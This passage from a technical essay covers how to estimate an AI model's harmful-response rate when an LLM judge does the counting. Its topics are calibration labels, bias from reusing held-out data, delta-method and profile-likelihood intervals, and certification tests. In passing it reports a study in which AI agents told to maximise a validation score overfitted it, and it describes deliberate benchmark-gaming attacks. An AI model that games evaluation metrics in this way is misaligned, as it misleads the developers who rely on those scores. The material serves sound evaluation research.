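But the developer wouldn't know which of these cases applied. The error from splitting is almost all sampling error, which an interval can account for. The bias from reuse depends on how many prompts the developer tried and how similar they were, which nobody may know after 50 rounds of revision. A split is therefore most attractive when the developer needs a trustworthy interval. When labels are very scarce, cross-fitting makes better use of them than a single split, because every label can be used in turn for tuning and for measurement.

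### Variation between retuned judges

A developer who repeated the tuning with another sample of labels would get a different judge. One could object that the error bar should include this variation, which can be large. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 classifiers on image and text tasks, drawing new data, settings and random starting weights for each run. The standard deviation of accuracy between runs was 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and 1.2 to 1.4 points on MRPC, a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing. Part of this variation comes from the test data, which also changed with each run.

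If the claim is about the frozen judge, or about the true rate estimated with it, the error bar should not include this variation. Another judge would flag a different share of responses, but it would also have different error rates, and the correction accounts for both. The developer needs only the error rates of the judge that did the counting, and has already measured them.

A claim about the tuning procedure does need to account for variation between tuning runs. To show that a prompt-tuning method such as *AutoRefine* produces accurate judges, researchers need to run it several times, because a single good result may be luck. Fregonara and colleagues cite Picard (2021), which tried up to 10,000 random seeds for image classifiers. Accuracy varied little on average, but it was easy to find seeds that did much better or worse.

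If a developer retunes its judge for every release and publishes raw flagged rates, a change in the rate between releases may come from the judge rather than the model. Running the old and new models' responses through one frozen judge removes that source of variation, though the judge's error rates may still differ between the two models. Correcting each rate for judge error with its own calibration set also works.

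Retuning is still a useful check. Nachman notes that physicists often estimate the precision part of the uncertainty by repeating the training from different random starting points. If the results vary a lot, a better classifier can probably be found. A developer can also apply two frozen judges to the same reporting set and correct both rates. If the corrected rates differ by more than sampling error can explain, at least one judge's error rates were different on the reporting set than on the calibration set.

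### Using a held-out set more than once

Held-out labels lose their value if the developer keeps using them to revise the classifier. If they calibrate a judge, find its specificity too low, edit the prompt and recalibrate on the same labels, the calibration set has become a tuning set.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, show that checking a classifier's attributes against held-out data can inflate its measured accuracy on that data. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by coin flip, so any classifier would be right about half the time on new data. A simulated analyst picked attributes that correlated with the label in the training set, kept only those whose correlation had the same sign in the held-out set, and combined 500 of them into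 a classifier. Its accuracy was over 63% on both sets.

Dwork and colleagues' solution is Thresholdout, an algorithm that controls the analyst's access to the held-out set. When the analyst checks a classifier, the algorithm compares the classifier's average scores on the training and held-out sets. If they differ by less than a threshold with random noise added, the analyst gets the training score and learns almost nothing about the held-out labels. Otherwise, the analyst gets the held-out score plus noise, and the algorithm deducts one from a fixed budget. Once the budget runs out, the algorithm returns no more scores. The noise hides the influence of any single item, so the analyst can't fit later choices to individual labels. In the coin-flip experiment, this prevented the overfitting.

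With a large held-out set, Thresholdout can answer a very large number of questions, provided that few of them reveal overfitting. Its guarantee is of little use with a few hundred labels, because answering 20 questions to within five percentage points with 95% confidence requires about 4.5 million held-out items, even with the smallest budget. Dwork and colleagues did not intend the values in their proof for direct use, and they used much looser ones in their experiment.

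Blum and Hardt's *The Ladder* (2015) proposes a simpler method for the public leaderboards of machine learning competitions. The method publishes a new score only when an entry clearly beats the best one so far. However, *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes a weakness in this method that leads to severe overfitting when the sample is small.

### Evidence from reused benchmarks

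In practice, reuse has often done less damage than the theory allows. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected the new ImageNet images mentioned earlier and did the same for CIFAR-10. Accuracy dropped by 3 to 15% on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14% on ImageNet. Sampling error was too small to explain the drop, which left overfitting to the old images or a difference between the old and new images. If overfitting were the cause, the newest models should have lost the most, because they came after years of tuning on the same test set. Instead, more accurate models lost less, with each point gained on the old test set corresponding to about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 on the new ImageNet ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder.

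Competitions on the website Kaggle offer another check, because entrants see their scores on a public leaderboard while the final ranking uses separate data. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) finds that the two scores generally move together, though with considerable variance. But *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) reports that in a contest to detect the Higgs boson, the team that led the public leaderboard finished eighth after adjusting its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score.

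Fregonara and colleagues recently measured the effect directly. In each run they trained models with 30 random settings, then compared the model that scored best on the test set with the one that scored best on a separate validation set. Choosing on the test set raised the reported accuracy by 0.1 to 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and by 1.0 to 1.6 points on MRPC. When they tested the CIFAR-10 models on independent images, this advantage was indistinguishable from noise. The ranking of model types hardly changed, and they argue that tuning on the test set is fairly harmless if everyone does it.

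That conclusion is about rankings, but correcting a safety rate uses the error rates themselves, and the earlier example showed how much a single point of specificity can matter. MRPC is also the closer comparison because it has only about 4,000 examples in total, though that is still many more than most judges' labelled sets. Schneider and colleagues' *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) describes earlier work in which scores often got worse between validation and test data, especially with around 1,000 observations or fewer. Fregonara and colleagues also chose their settings at random, and warn that a person or algorithm that learns from earlier results could overfit more.

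AI agents now do some of this adaptive tuning. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus develop models for eight tasks, in some cases over several hundred attempts. The agents saw only their score on a validation set, and that score stayed close to the score on hidden data. Bertran and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of successful strategies, most of which they could convey to a new agent in 32 tokens with little loss in performance. When they gave agents the validation data and told them to maximise the score above all else, the validation score was more than 10% better than the score on hidden data at 38 of 102 checkpoints.

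Tuning a judge's prompt falls between these conditions. An LLM assistant that reads each disagreement sees individual labels, which the well-behaved agents could not. But nobody normally tells it to raise agreement at any cost, and a prompt can hold fewer memorised examples than a model trained on them.

Bertran and colleagues also tested a version in which the agent learned only whether each attempt beat the previous best. It did about as well, and the restriction allows a bound on the overfitting. The validation score is within √(ln(2N/δ) / 2n) of the true one, where N is the number of possible sequences of answers, n is the number of labels and δ is the allowed probability of error. For the seventh improvement in 50 attempts, N is about 14 million. The bound is then 4.7 percentage points with 5,000 labels, but about 19 with 300. A tighter formula narrows this by up to half, but the result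 is still far too wide for estimating a false positive rate of 3%.

Safety evaluations have a further difficulty because developers look at many numbers at once. Anthropic's harmless response rate, for instance, covers many policy areas and languages. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) proves that the number of labels needed in the worst case can grow exponentially with the number of criteria. Allouah and Duchi also attacked four LLM benchmarks by submitting thousands of random combinations of two models and using the feedback to build a final entry. This entry came first on the reused data but not on held-out data in 49% of trials when the feedback was a single overall score, and in 95% when it included scores for each task. These attacks were deliberate, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development has the same problem.

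None of these studies gives a developer with 300 labels much reason to consult a calibration set repeatedly. A developer who may need more than one look can divide the calibration labels into batches in advance and use a new batch each time. Using three equal batches would raise the calibration part of the standard error by a factor of about 1.7. The developer can add used batches to the tuning set. The final estimate remains valid as long as the developer decides to stop tuning before seeing the last batch and publishes whatever result it gives.

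## Estimating the classifier's error rates and widening the interval

Fresh labels remove the optimistic bias from a frozen judge's measured error rates, but these rates are still estimates from a few hundred responses. An error in the flagged rate (p), the sensitivity (q1) or the specificity (q0) changes the corrected rate, so the interval should account for uncertainty in all three.

### Adding up the variances

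A small error in p, q0 or q1 changes the estimate by roughly the error times the slope of the Rogan–Gladen formula with respect to that quantity. Differentiating θ = (p + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1) gives a slope of 1/J for p, (1 − θ)/J for q0 and −θ/J for q1, where J = q0 + q1 − 1.

The estimate of p comes from the reporting set, the estimate of q0 from the harmless calibration responses and the estimate of q1 from the calibration violations. No response counts towards more than one of them, so their errors are independent. The variance of the corrected rate is then the sum of the three variances, each multiplied by its squared slope:

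Var(θ) ≈ [Var(p) + (1 − θ)²Var(q0) + θ²Var(q1)] / (q0 + q1 − 1)².

This approach is the delta method, which Lee and colleagues use to derive the formula for LLM judges. Each variance on the right-hand side is the usual variance of a proportion. For example, Var(q0) is q0(1 − q0)/m0, where m0 is the number of labelled harmless responses.

In the running example, the judge flagged 600 of 10,000 responses. It also flagged 90 of 100 labelled violations and 6 of 200 labelled harmless responses. The formula gives the standard error of 1.4 percentage points quoted earlier. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the corrected rate of 3.4%, from 0.8% to 6.1%. It is more than five times as wide as the interval for the raw flagged rate (5.5% to 6.5%).

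About 95% of the variance comes from the specificity, 4% from the reporting set and under 1% from the sensitivity. The table shows that most kinds of extra data would help little if the estimated rates stayed the same.

| Data | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| As in the example | 1.37 |
| 90,000 more responses for the judge to label | 1.35 |
| 100 more labelled violations | 1.37 |
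| 100 more labelled harmless responses | 1.13 |

Halving the standard error would take about 940 labelled harmless responses instead of 200.

### An interval for small counts

The plain interval works badly when the judge makes few mistakes on the calibration set. If the judge had flagged none of the 200 harmless responses, the formula would set its specificity to exactly 100%, with no uncertainty. A symmetric interval is also unreliable with only six flags. Wilson's method, a standard way to compute an interval for a proportion, gives a range of 1.4% to 6.4% for the false positive rate.

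Lee and colleagues use an adjusted interval that Lang and Reiczigel published in 2014 for estimates of disease prevalence. The analyst first adds one imaginary flagged response and one imaginary unflagged response to each labelled class, and about two of each to the reporting set. The analyst then applies the delta-method formula to the adjusted rates, shifts the centre of the interval slightly to allow for the curvature of the Rogan–Gladen formula, and cuts off any part of the interval below 0 or above 1.

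In the example, the adjustment raises the false positive rate from 3% to 3.5% and lowers the centre of the interval from 3.4% to 2.9%. The interval now runs from 0% to 5.8%. Unlike the plain interval, it includes the possibility that none of the responses are violations.

The adjusted interval is also more reliable in this example. If the example's estimates were the true values and the developer repeated the whole study many times, the plain interval would contain the true rate about 92% of the time and the adjusted one about 96%. When the plain interval misses, it is nearly always too high, because a calibration set that happens to contain few false alarms both raises the corrected rate and shrinks its error bar.

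Lee and colleagues tested the adjusted interval in simulations with 1,000 reported items and 200 calibration labels. The judge had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, and the true rate varied from 0 to 100%. Over 10,000 repetitions at each rate, the adjusted interval contained the true rate close to 95% of the time. Intervals around the raw rate almost never contained it, except at a few values where the judge's false positives and false negatives nearly cancelled out.

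They also used real votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. They estimated how often each of six models won, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and a random 10% of the votes for calibration. Over 100 random splits, the intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide. The splits reuse the same votes, so they are not 100 independent tests.

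With intervals this wide, correction can make comparisons worse. When GPT-4.1 was the judge, the raw rates ranked all six models correctly in 86% of splits, and the corrected rates in only 46%. When 40% of the votes were used for calibration, the corrected rates ranked the models correctly in 75% of splits, compared with 61% for the raw rates. For two other judges, whose raw rates rarely or never gave the right order, correction helped even with the smaller calibration set.

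Some safety graders give a severity score instead of a yes or no. For these, Lee and colleagues replace the two error rates with a table of probabilities, one for each combination of true and assigned category. Estimating more probabilities from the same labels adds noise. In a simulation with six categories and 200 labels, one middle category truly contained 300 of the 1,000 items. The grader put an average of 322 there, and the correction changed the estimate to 280 but more than tripled the standard error. The correction did reduce the error in four of the other five categories.

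### Where to spend the labels

The variance formula also shows how to divide a fixed number of labels. When the judge is fairly accurate, Lee and colleagues show that the interval is shortest if

m0 ≈ (1/p − 1) × √[(1 − q0)/(1 − q1)] × m1,

where m1 is the number of labelled violations. Since q0 and q1 are unknown at the start, the developer first labels a pilot sample of, say, ten violations and ten harmless responses. The developer uses the pilot to estimate the ratio of the judge's two error rates, then chooses the remaining labels to match the formula.

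For the example's error rates, the rule would divide 300 labels into about 31 violations and 269 harmless responses. The standard error would be 1.2 points, compared with 1.4 for the actual split of 100 and 200 and 1.6 for an equal split. The rule uses the flagged rate p in place of the true rate θ, although p is nearly twice θ here. With θ, the rule would call for about 18 violations, but the standard error would barely change.

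A developer can't choose responses by their true class without labelling them first. However, a random sample of 300 responses from a model with a true violation rate of 3.4% would contain about ten violations and 290 harmless responses, which also gives a standard error of about 1.2 points. So collecting extra violations is of little use when the true rate is low, unless the developer needs an accurate estimate of sensitivity for another reason.

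With a random sample, the developer could also ignore the judge and count the violations that the annotators found. With 300 labels, this direct count has a standard error of about 1.05 percentage points, which is smaller than that of the corrected rate with 10,000 judged responses. Direct counts vary little when violations are rare, but the corrected rate still has to account for the judge's false alarms.

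Lee and colleagues work out when the judge is worth using. With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 97%, the corrected rate has a smaller variance than direct counting only if the true rate is between about 4.4% and 88%, even with unlimited reporting data. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, the judge can't help at any true rate unless both exceed 85.4%. Lee and colleagues compared seven judges with this condition using the Chatbot Arena votes, and none met it. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, however, which is another benchmark of human preferences, so the result depends on the task as well as the judge. Developers can combine the two estimates by correcting with labelled residuals.

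### Testing a model against a limit

Sometimes the developer needs a decision instead of an interval, such as whether fewer than 5% of a model's responses are violations. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test for this that accounts for uncertainty in the judge's error rates.

The null hypothesis is that the model is unsafe, meaning that its true rate is at or above a limit L. The developer certifies the model only if the data reject this hypothesis. At the 5% level, a model whose true rate is exactly L should pass no more than 5% of the time.

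The judge's flags don't measure the true rate directly, so the developer translates the limit into a flagged rate. If the true rate were L, the judge would flag a share

L′ = q1·L + (1 − q0)(1 − L).

For a 5% limit, the example's judge would flag 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.03 × 0.95, or 7.35% of responses. The observed flagged rate of 6% is lower, but it might be lower by chance. The developer therefore sets a cut-off some distance below L′:

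cut-off = L′ − 1.645 × √[ L′(1 − L′)/n + L²·q1(1 − q1)/m1 + (1 − L)²·q0(1 − q0)/m0 ].

In a normal distribution, 5% of the probability lies more than 1.645 standard deviations above the mean. The first term under the square root is the sampling variance of the flagged rate over n reported responses. The other two terms allow for error in the estimated sensitivity and specificity.

If the developer knew the judge's error rates exactly, only the first term would remain, so the cut-off would be 6.9% and the model would pass. With all three terms, the cut-off is 5.4% and the model fails. It would pass with about 450 labelled harmless responses instead of 200, if the estimated specificity stayed at 97%. With the labels available, the lowest limit the model would pass is 5.7%.

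Feng and colleagues call the loss from not knowing the error rates the "oracle gap" and prove that it persists however many responses the judge labels. With known error rates, a model like the one in the example, with a true rate of 3.4%, would almost always pass a 5% limit. With estimated error rates, it would pass only about a quarter of the time. A direct test on 300 randomly chosen human labels would pass it about 29% of the time, so the judge doesn't help here either.

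The gap narrows if the developer already knows roughly how often the judge errs. When Feng and colleagues restricted the estimated error rates to a plausible range, safe models became more likely to pass. In their most precise versions, the range extended only 1% to 5% on either side of the true value, and few developers could know the error rates that precisely in advance. If the true rate lies outside the range, unsafe models can pass the test too often.

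### Experiments on toxicity and safety data

Feng and colleagues first tried the test on simulated labels, with a 25% limit, 100 human labels and 10,000 judged responses. The false certification rate stayed under 5% even when the judge wrongly flagged half of the acceptable responses. But with such a poor judge, safe models were no more likely to pass than with human labels alone.

They then used two datasets of online comments, Jigsaw and Hate Speech Offensive. The models under test were small language models that classified comments as toxic or hateful, and a wrong classification counted as a failure. Larger models judged whether each classification was right. A third experiment used SafeRLHF, a dataset with human safety labels for responses from Alpaca-7B, an early open chatbot. In each setting, the researchers drew new labelled and judged samples 1,000 times and ran the test for limits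 between 1% and 99%.

The false certification rate stayed around or below the 5% target in all three datasets. Safe models passed more often than in a test using only the human labels when the judges were accurate, and less often when the judges were weak. Prediction-powered inference, a method based on labelled residuals, usually did better still, but no method matched the test with known error rates.

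These results support the formula mainly for failure rates much higher than a released model's rate of harmful responses. For example, one of the hate speech classifiers was wrong on 41% of comments. When only a few percent of responses are harmful, there are far fewer violations for measuring sensitivity.

### Does the guarantee hold with few labels?

Feng and colleagues prove that the false-certification rate is at most 5% plus a remainder that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n + 1/√m1 + 1/√m0. They describe this guarantee as holding in finite samples, but they do not give the constant that multiplies the sum. In the example the sum is 0.18, so a constant of 1 would allow a false-certification rate of 23%. The remainder comes from treating proportions as normally distributed, which they acknowledge may be inaccurate with very small calibration sets or rare failures.

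The actual error can be well below this bound. If the true rate were exactly 5% and the error rates of the example's judge matched their estimates, the model would pass only about 2% of the time. A calibration set with unusually many false alarms raises the translated limit, but it also increases the estimated variance, which pushes the cut-off back down.

An overestimated sensitivity has no such safeguard. Suppose a judge never raises a false alarm and catches 90% of violations, and the developer measures its sensitivity on ten violations. The judge will catch all ten about 35% of the time, and the formula will then treat its sensitivity as 100% with no variance. With a 10% limit and 10,000 judged responses, a model exactly at the limit would nearly always pass in those cases, so the overall false-certification rate would be about one in three instead of 5%.

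Feng and colleagues include a real case of false certification from the hate speech data. The classifier's true error rate was 41%, above the limit of 30%. In a sample of 25 human labels, the judge caught all eight errors but also flagged nine of the 17 correct classifications, which put the translated limit at 67%. The classifier passed because the judge flagged 44.7% of the reporting set, which was below the translated limit.

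Comparing the estimated rates with the share of the reporting set that the judge flagged would have caught this. A judge that flagged 53% of correct classifications and all of the errors would have flagged at least 53% of the set. This judge flagged less than that, so the Rogan–Gladen formula would have returned a negative error rate. In three other samples of 25 labels that the paper describes, the same judge's estimated false positive rates were 0%, 8% and 16%.

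The proof establishes the 5% only as an average over calibration sets, although the theorem's wording also suggests that it applies to any given set. If a particular set overstates the translated limit, judging more responses makes a false certificate more likely. A developer who uses one calibration set for ten models may certify several unsafe ones because of the same overstated limit.

Feng and colleagues suggest exact methods such as Clopper–Pearson bounds, which are based on the binomial distribution. In the example, the developer could calculate exact bounds for p, q0 and q1 separately, allotting a third of the 5% error to each. Combining the least favourable values would put the upper limit on the true rate at about 6.8%, compared with 5.7% from the normal approximation. Fitting the three rates together by likelihood usually gives a narrower interval than combining separate worst cases.

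### Reused labels and weak judges

The variance formula assumes that the calibration labels were not used to tune the judge, and it has no term for the number of prompts the developer tried. If reusing those labels for tuning overstated the specificity by one point, the coverage of a nominal 95% interval in the example would fall to roughly 87%. The interval would also be slightly narrower because the specificity would appear higher.

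For the certification test, overstating the specificity lowers the translated limit and makes a model less likely to pass. Trying several judges and choosing one that lets the model pass makes a pass more likely. Feng and colleagues say developers should choose the judge on separate labels or use a correction such as Bonferroni's, which divides the 5% by the number of judges tried. With 20 prompts written in advance, Bonferroni's correction would lower the cut-off in the example from 5.4% to 4.0%.

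The formula also breaks down as q0 + q1 approaches 1, because it divides by the square of J. Suppose a judge has a sensitivity and specificity of 55% each, and the developer measures each on 100 labels. If half the responses are violations, the formula gives a standard error of about 35 percentage points. That figure is itself unreliable, because J is only 0.1 and its estimate has a standard error of 0.07. About 8% of calibration sets would give an estimate of J at or below zero, which would make the judge look no better than chance.

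Feng and colleagues' test works better with a weak judge because it never divides by J. When the judge is weak, the translated limit is barely above the flagged rate of a perfectly safe model, so the test rarely certifies any model. The developer learns that the judge is too weak to show whether the model is safe enough, whereas the Rogan–Gladen formula could return almost any rate.

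## Profile likelihood: fitting the safety rate and the classifier's errors together

The delta-method interval and the certification test both treat estimated proportions as normally distributed, which is a poor approximation when a judge raises only a few false alarms on the calibration set. Particle physicists usually use the profile likelihood instead. They write the probability of all the data as a function of the quantity they want to estimate and every nuisance parameter. Then, for each value of that quantity, they set the nuisance parameters to the values that fit the data best and measure how good the fit is.

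### The joint likelihood

The running example contains three independent counts. The judge flagged 600 of 10,000 reported responses, 90 of 100 labelled violations and 6 of 200 labelled harmless responses. Each count follows a binomial distribution, so the likelihood is a product of three terms (leaving out constants):

L(θ, q1, q0) = p^600 (1 − p)^9400 × q1^90 (1 − q1)^10 × q0^194 (1 − q0)^6,

where p = q1·θ + (1 − q0)(1 − θ), as before. The true rate θ appears only in the first term, but q1 and q0 appear in the first term and in one of the others, which ties the three sets of data together.

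The likelihood is highest at a sensitivity of 90%, a specificity of 97% and a true rate of 3.4%. This true rate equals the Rogan–Gladen estimate, because three unknown rates can match three observed proportions exactly. But the two methods give different intervals.

To get the profile likelihood, the analyst fixes θ at some value, finds the q1 and q0 that make L as large as possible, and records the result. The analyst then repeats this for other values of θ. The usual summary is twice the drop in the logarithm of the likelihood from its overall maximum:

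D(θ) = 2 [log L(best fit) − log L(best fit with θ fixed)].

By Wilks' theorem, D at the true θ follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom in large samples, whatever the values of the nuisance parameters. A value drawn from that distribution exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time, so the 95% interval contains every θ for which D is at most 3.84. At the ends of the interval, the profile likelihood is about 15% of its maximum.

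| True rate θ | Best-fitting false positive rate | Best-fitting sensitivity | D(θ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.9% | 90.0% | 3.81 |
| 2% | 4.2% | 90.1% | 0.87 |
| 3.4% | 3.0% | 90.0% | 0 |
| 5% | 1.7% | 89.2% | 1.81 |
| 5.5% | 1.4% | 88.5% | 3.62 |
| 6% | 1.1% | 87.4% | 6.45 |

The profile likelihood interval runs from 0% to 5.5%. It barely includes zero, where D is 3.81, whereas the delta-method interval runs from 0.8% to 6.1%.

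The interval extends further below the estimate than above it because of the six false alarms. If there were no violations, every flag would be a false alarm, so the false positive rate would have to be about 5.9%. We would then expect the judge to flag about 12 of the 200 harmless responses, and seeing only six would be unlikely but not extraordinary. If the true violation rate were 6%, the false positive rate would have to be about 1%. We would then expect about two false alarms, and six would be very surprising. The delta method misses this difference because it gives a symmetric interval.

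The profile likelihood also works when the delta method fails. If the judge had flagged none of the 200 harmless responses, the fit would still allow a false positive rate of up to about 1%. If a judge can barely distinguish violations from harmless responses, the curve is nearly flat and the interval covers most of the range from 0 to 100%.

The certification test is one-sided at the 5% level, so its cut-off for D is 2.71 instead of 3.84. The upper limit on the true rate is then 5.3%, so the model in the example would still narrowly fail a 5% limit.

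### Zero as a boundary

Wilks' theorem assumes that the true value is not at the edge of the range of possible values. A violation rate can't be negative, so the theorem doesn't hold when the true rate is zero. In that case, the best fit would also be zero in about half of all studies, making D(0) zero. A cut-off of 3.84 would therefore wrongly exclude zero in about 2.5% of large studies instead of 5%.

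The cut-off can come from simulation instead of the theorem. For each candidate θ, the analyst sets q1 and q0 to their best-fitting values, generates many artificial studies, computes D for each, and sets the cut-off at the value that 5% of the Ds exceed. In the example, about 3% of simulated studies with no violations would produce a D(0) of 3.81 or more. An interval with simulated cut-offs would therefore start slightly above zero, whereas the standard interval contains zero. A developer shouldn't attach much importance to whether the interval just includes or just excludes zero.

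Away from the boundary, the standard cut-off works well in this example. If the example's estimates were the true values, the profile-likelihood interval would contain the true rate about 95% of the time, compared with 92% for the plain delta-method interval. When the profile-likelihood interval missed the true rate, it would sometimes be too high and sometimes too low.

### Adding a suspected bias

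So far we have assumed that the false positive rate is the same on the calibration and reporting sets. A developer who doubts this can add another nuisance parameter, b, and set the false positive rate on the reporting set to 1 − q0 + b. The counts alone can't determine b. If b could take any value, every true rate from 0% to 6.7% would fit the data perfectly.

Physicists handle this with a constraint term, which lowers the likelihood as a nuisance parameter moves away from its expected value. *Uncertainty Aware Learning for High Energy Physics* (Ghosh, Nachman and Whiteson, 2021) uses the common Gaussian form. In the example, the Gaussian term adds b²/τ² to D, where τ is how large the shift might plausibly be. With τ set to one percentage point, the interval for the true rate widens from 0–5.5% to 0–6.5%.

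The constraint represents systematic uncertainty. Even with unlimited reporting data and calibration labels, the example's interval would still run from 1.2% to 5.6% if τ stayed the same. Only better information about b could narrow it. Ghosh and colleagues note that if a separate measurement constrains a nuisance parameter, its likelihood can replace the Gaussian. The 200 harmless labels already constrain q0 in this way. Ghosh and colleagues also warn that systematic uncertainties often involve guesswork. If the developer guesses τ, the interval depends on that guess.

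Optimism can enter the model in the same way, but its direction is known, so the constraint should be centred away from zero. If the developer believed that tuning had overstated the specificity by about one point, the term would be centred on a shift of one point, and the best-fitting true rate would fall to 2.3%. The size of that shift has to be estimated separately, for example from held-out labels or a resampling study like that of Levis and colleagues. Profiling doesn't detect data reuse. A developer who chose the judge's prompt on the 300 calibration labels would enter the same counts into the likelihood and get the same interval as one who hadn't used those labels to choose the prompt.

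In physics, the data often help estimate nuisance parameters, because the analysis uses a histogram with many bins instead of a single count. A developer whose judge returns a score could do the same. With K score bins, the reporting set supplies K − 1 independent proportions, and estimating θ takes only one of them. If violations and harmless responses each have their own distribution over the bins, the other K − 2 can be used to check whether those distributions carry over to the reporting set. A flag has only two bins, so it leaves no proportions for this check. Even with more bins, the check would miss a shift that changes the proportions in the same way a change in the true rate would.

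### Treating the choice of model as unknown

Sometimes the uncertainty is about which function describes the data. Physicists studying Higgs bosons that decay into two photons look for a small bump on a large, smooth background whose exact shape can't be derived from theory. *Handling uncertainties in background shapes* (Dauncey, Kenzie and colleagues, 2014) introduced discrete profiling for this analysis at CMS, one of the large LHC experiments. The method treats the choice of function as a nuisance parameter that can take only a few values.

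The analyst fits each candidate function separately and plots its profile-likelihood curve. The final result is the envelope, which follows the lowest of these curves at each point. If a function fits badly, its curve lies above the envelope everywhere and doesn't affect the result. Adding a function nearly identical to another barely changes the envelope.

Dauncey and colleagues illustrate this with simulated data. They estimate the signal strength, which is the number of Higgs events divided by the number theory predicts. A power-law background gave 0.93, with a 68.3% interval from 0.43 to 1.40, and an exponential background gave 0.72. A straight line gave 0.01 but fitted too poorly to contribute to the envelope. With the envelope, the best estimate was still 0.93, and the interval extended down to 0.37.

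They then simulated many datasets from known backgrounds. Fitting a single wrong function could shift the estimate by an average of 0.5 standard errors, while discrete profiling kept the shift to about 0.1. Coverage was also good, even though the true function often wasn't the best fit. In one set of simulations, it fitted best only 34% of the time.

Functions with more parameters need a penalty, because otherwise the most flexible one will always be selected. Dauncey and colleagues add a constant c to D for each parameter. The Akaike criterion, a standard rule for comparing models, sets c to 2, but a value of 1 gave less bias and slightly better coverage. The CMS analysis used 1. A larger c narrows the interval and increases the bias. Some bias remained when the true background was a polynomial with five or six parameters, since few of the other candidates were flexible enough to match it.

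In *Gaussian Process Eigenmodes for Statistical and Systematic Uncertainties in Template Fits* (2026), the analyst fits one smooth background beforehand and doesn't revisit it, whereas discrete profiling lets the background change during the signal fit.

The same treatment does not suit a judge's threshold. The candidate background functions are all fitted to the same histogram, so their likelihoods can be compared, but changing the threshold changes the counts themselves. At almost any threshold, three rates can match three proportions exactly, so each threshold's curve touches zero at its own estimate and no threshold fits better than another. The envelope would only combine the intervals from all the thresholds.

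That combined interval is still valid if the developer listed the thresholds beforehand, since it contains the true rate at least as often as the interval from any one of them. It would usually be wider than necessary, though. Fitting the histogram of scores avoids choosing a threshold. Discrete profiling is better suited to real uncertainty about the model, such as whether the judge has one false positive rate for all languages or a separate one for each.

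### Should training account for nuisance parameters?

Physicists traditionally train a classifier to separate signal from background and deal with nuisance parameters afterwards. A classifier trained this way may depend heavily on a feature that the detector measures badly. The result is still accurate if the analysis accounts for this, but the interval is wider than it needs to be. Three alternatives include the nuisance parameters in training.

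One way to handle nuisance parameters is to make the classifier insensitive to them. In adversarial training, for example, a second network is trained to infer the nuisance parameter from the classifier's output, and the classifier is trained to prevent this. This simplifies the analysis, but Ghosh and colleagues give two reasons for caution. The classifier loses any useful information that varies with the nuisance parameter, and insensitivity can hide an uncertainty without removing it. Physicists often compare two simulation programs to estimate the uncertainty in their model of particle showers. A classifier trained to give the same answer for both may still be wrong about real showers, and the comparison will no longer reveal it. Similarly, a judge whose prompt was tuned to equalize its error rates on two older models could still have different error rates on a new one.

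Ghosh and colleagues argue for the opposite approach. They give the classifier the nuisance parameter as an extra input, so its decisions can change as the analyst tries different values. Their first test uses two overlapping clouds of points, signal and background, that rotate with the nuisance parameter. An ordinary classifier trained at one angle had an AUC (the probability that it scores a random signal point above a random background point) of 0.978 at that angle and 0.924 at another. The classifier that received the angle as an input had an AUC of 0.978 at both. A classifier completely insensitive to the angle would have been useless, because no fixed rule separates the clouds at every angle.

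The aware classifier also gave the narrowest profile likelihoods on simulated Higgs data when the energy scale of certain particles differed from its assumed value. When the scale matched that value, the ordinary classifier did as well. In both tests, the researchers built the expected histograms and the "observed" data from the same test set, because there were too few Higgs data to split into three. This is reasonable for comparing classifiers, but it can't be used to judge how the intervals would perform on new data.

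The third approach is to train directly for the narrowest final interval. In *Optimal statistical inference in the presence of systematic uncertainties*, Wunsch, Jörger and colleagues (2020) fill a histogram with a network's output, use the likelihood, with its nuisance parameters, to compute the variance of the signal strength, and adjust the network to reduce that variance. In a small artificial problem, the best possible interval was 19% narrower than the one from an ordinary classifier, and the new training reduced this gap to 4%. On simulated Higgs data, it narrowed the interval by 12%. They calculated these results on data the network hadn't trained on.

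*Development of systematic uncertainty-aware neural network trainings for binned-likelihood analyses* (CMS Collaboration, 2025) extended the method to a realistic Higgs measurement with 86 nuisance parameters. When the network only separated signal from background, the total uncertainty fell by 25%, although the statistical part rose slightly. In the full analysis with seven classes, the uncertainty fell by 12% for one way of producing Higgs bosons and 16% for another. These gains are expected rather than observed, because the collaboration replaced real collision counts with an Asimov data set, in which every count equals its predicted value. Both this study and that of Wunsch and colleagues take the idea of an Asimov data set from a standard 2011 reference on large-sample formulas for likelihood tests, by Cowan, Cranmer, Gross and Vitells.

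The CMS Collaboration also warns that the analyst must describe the uncertainties better than before, because the network relies on that description. If an unrelated nuisance parameter happens to cover a fault in the simulation, training may move the network to a region where that parameter has little effect, leaving the fault uncovered. Once training ends, the collaboration, like Nachman, treats the network as a fixed function that adds no uncertainty of its own.

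Developers can apply the same principle to a judge without training a network, by choosing the threshold that gives the narrowest interval for the true rate. Suppose a stricter threshold lowers the example judge's sensitivity from 90% to 70% and raises its specificity from 97% to 99.5%. Youden's J falls from 0.87 to about 0.70, so a developer following the usual rule would reject the stricter threshold. But with the same number of labels, the variance formula gives it a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points instead of 1.4. The developer should choose the threshold on the tuning set. The final interval should come from the likelihood, because only about one false alarm is expected among 200 harmless responses.

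### A competition for intervals

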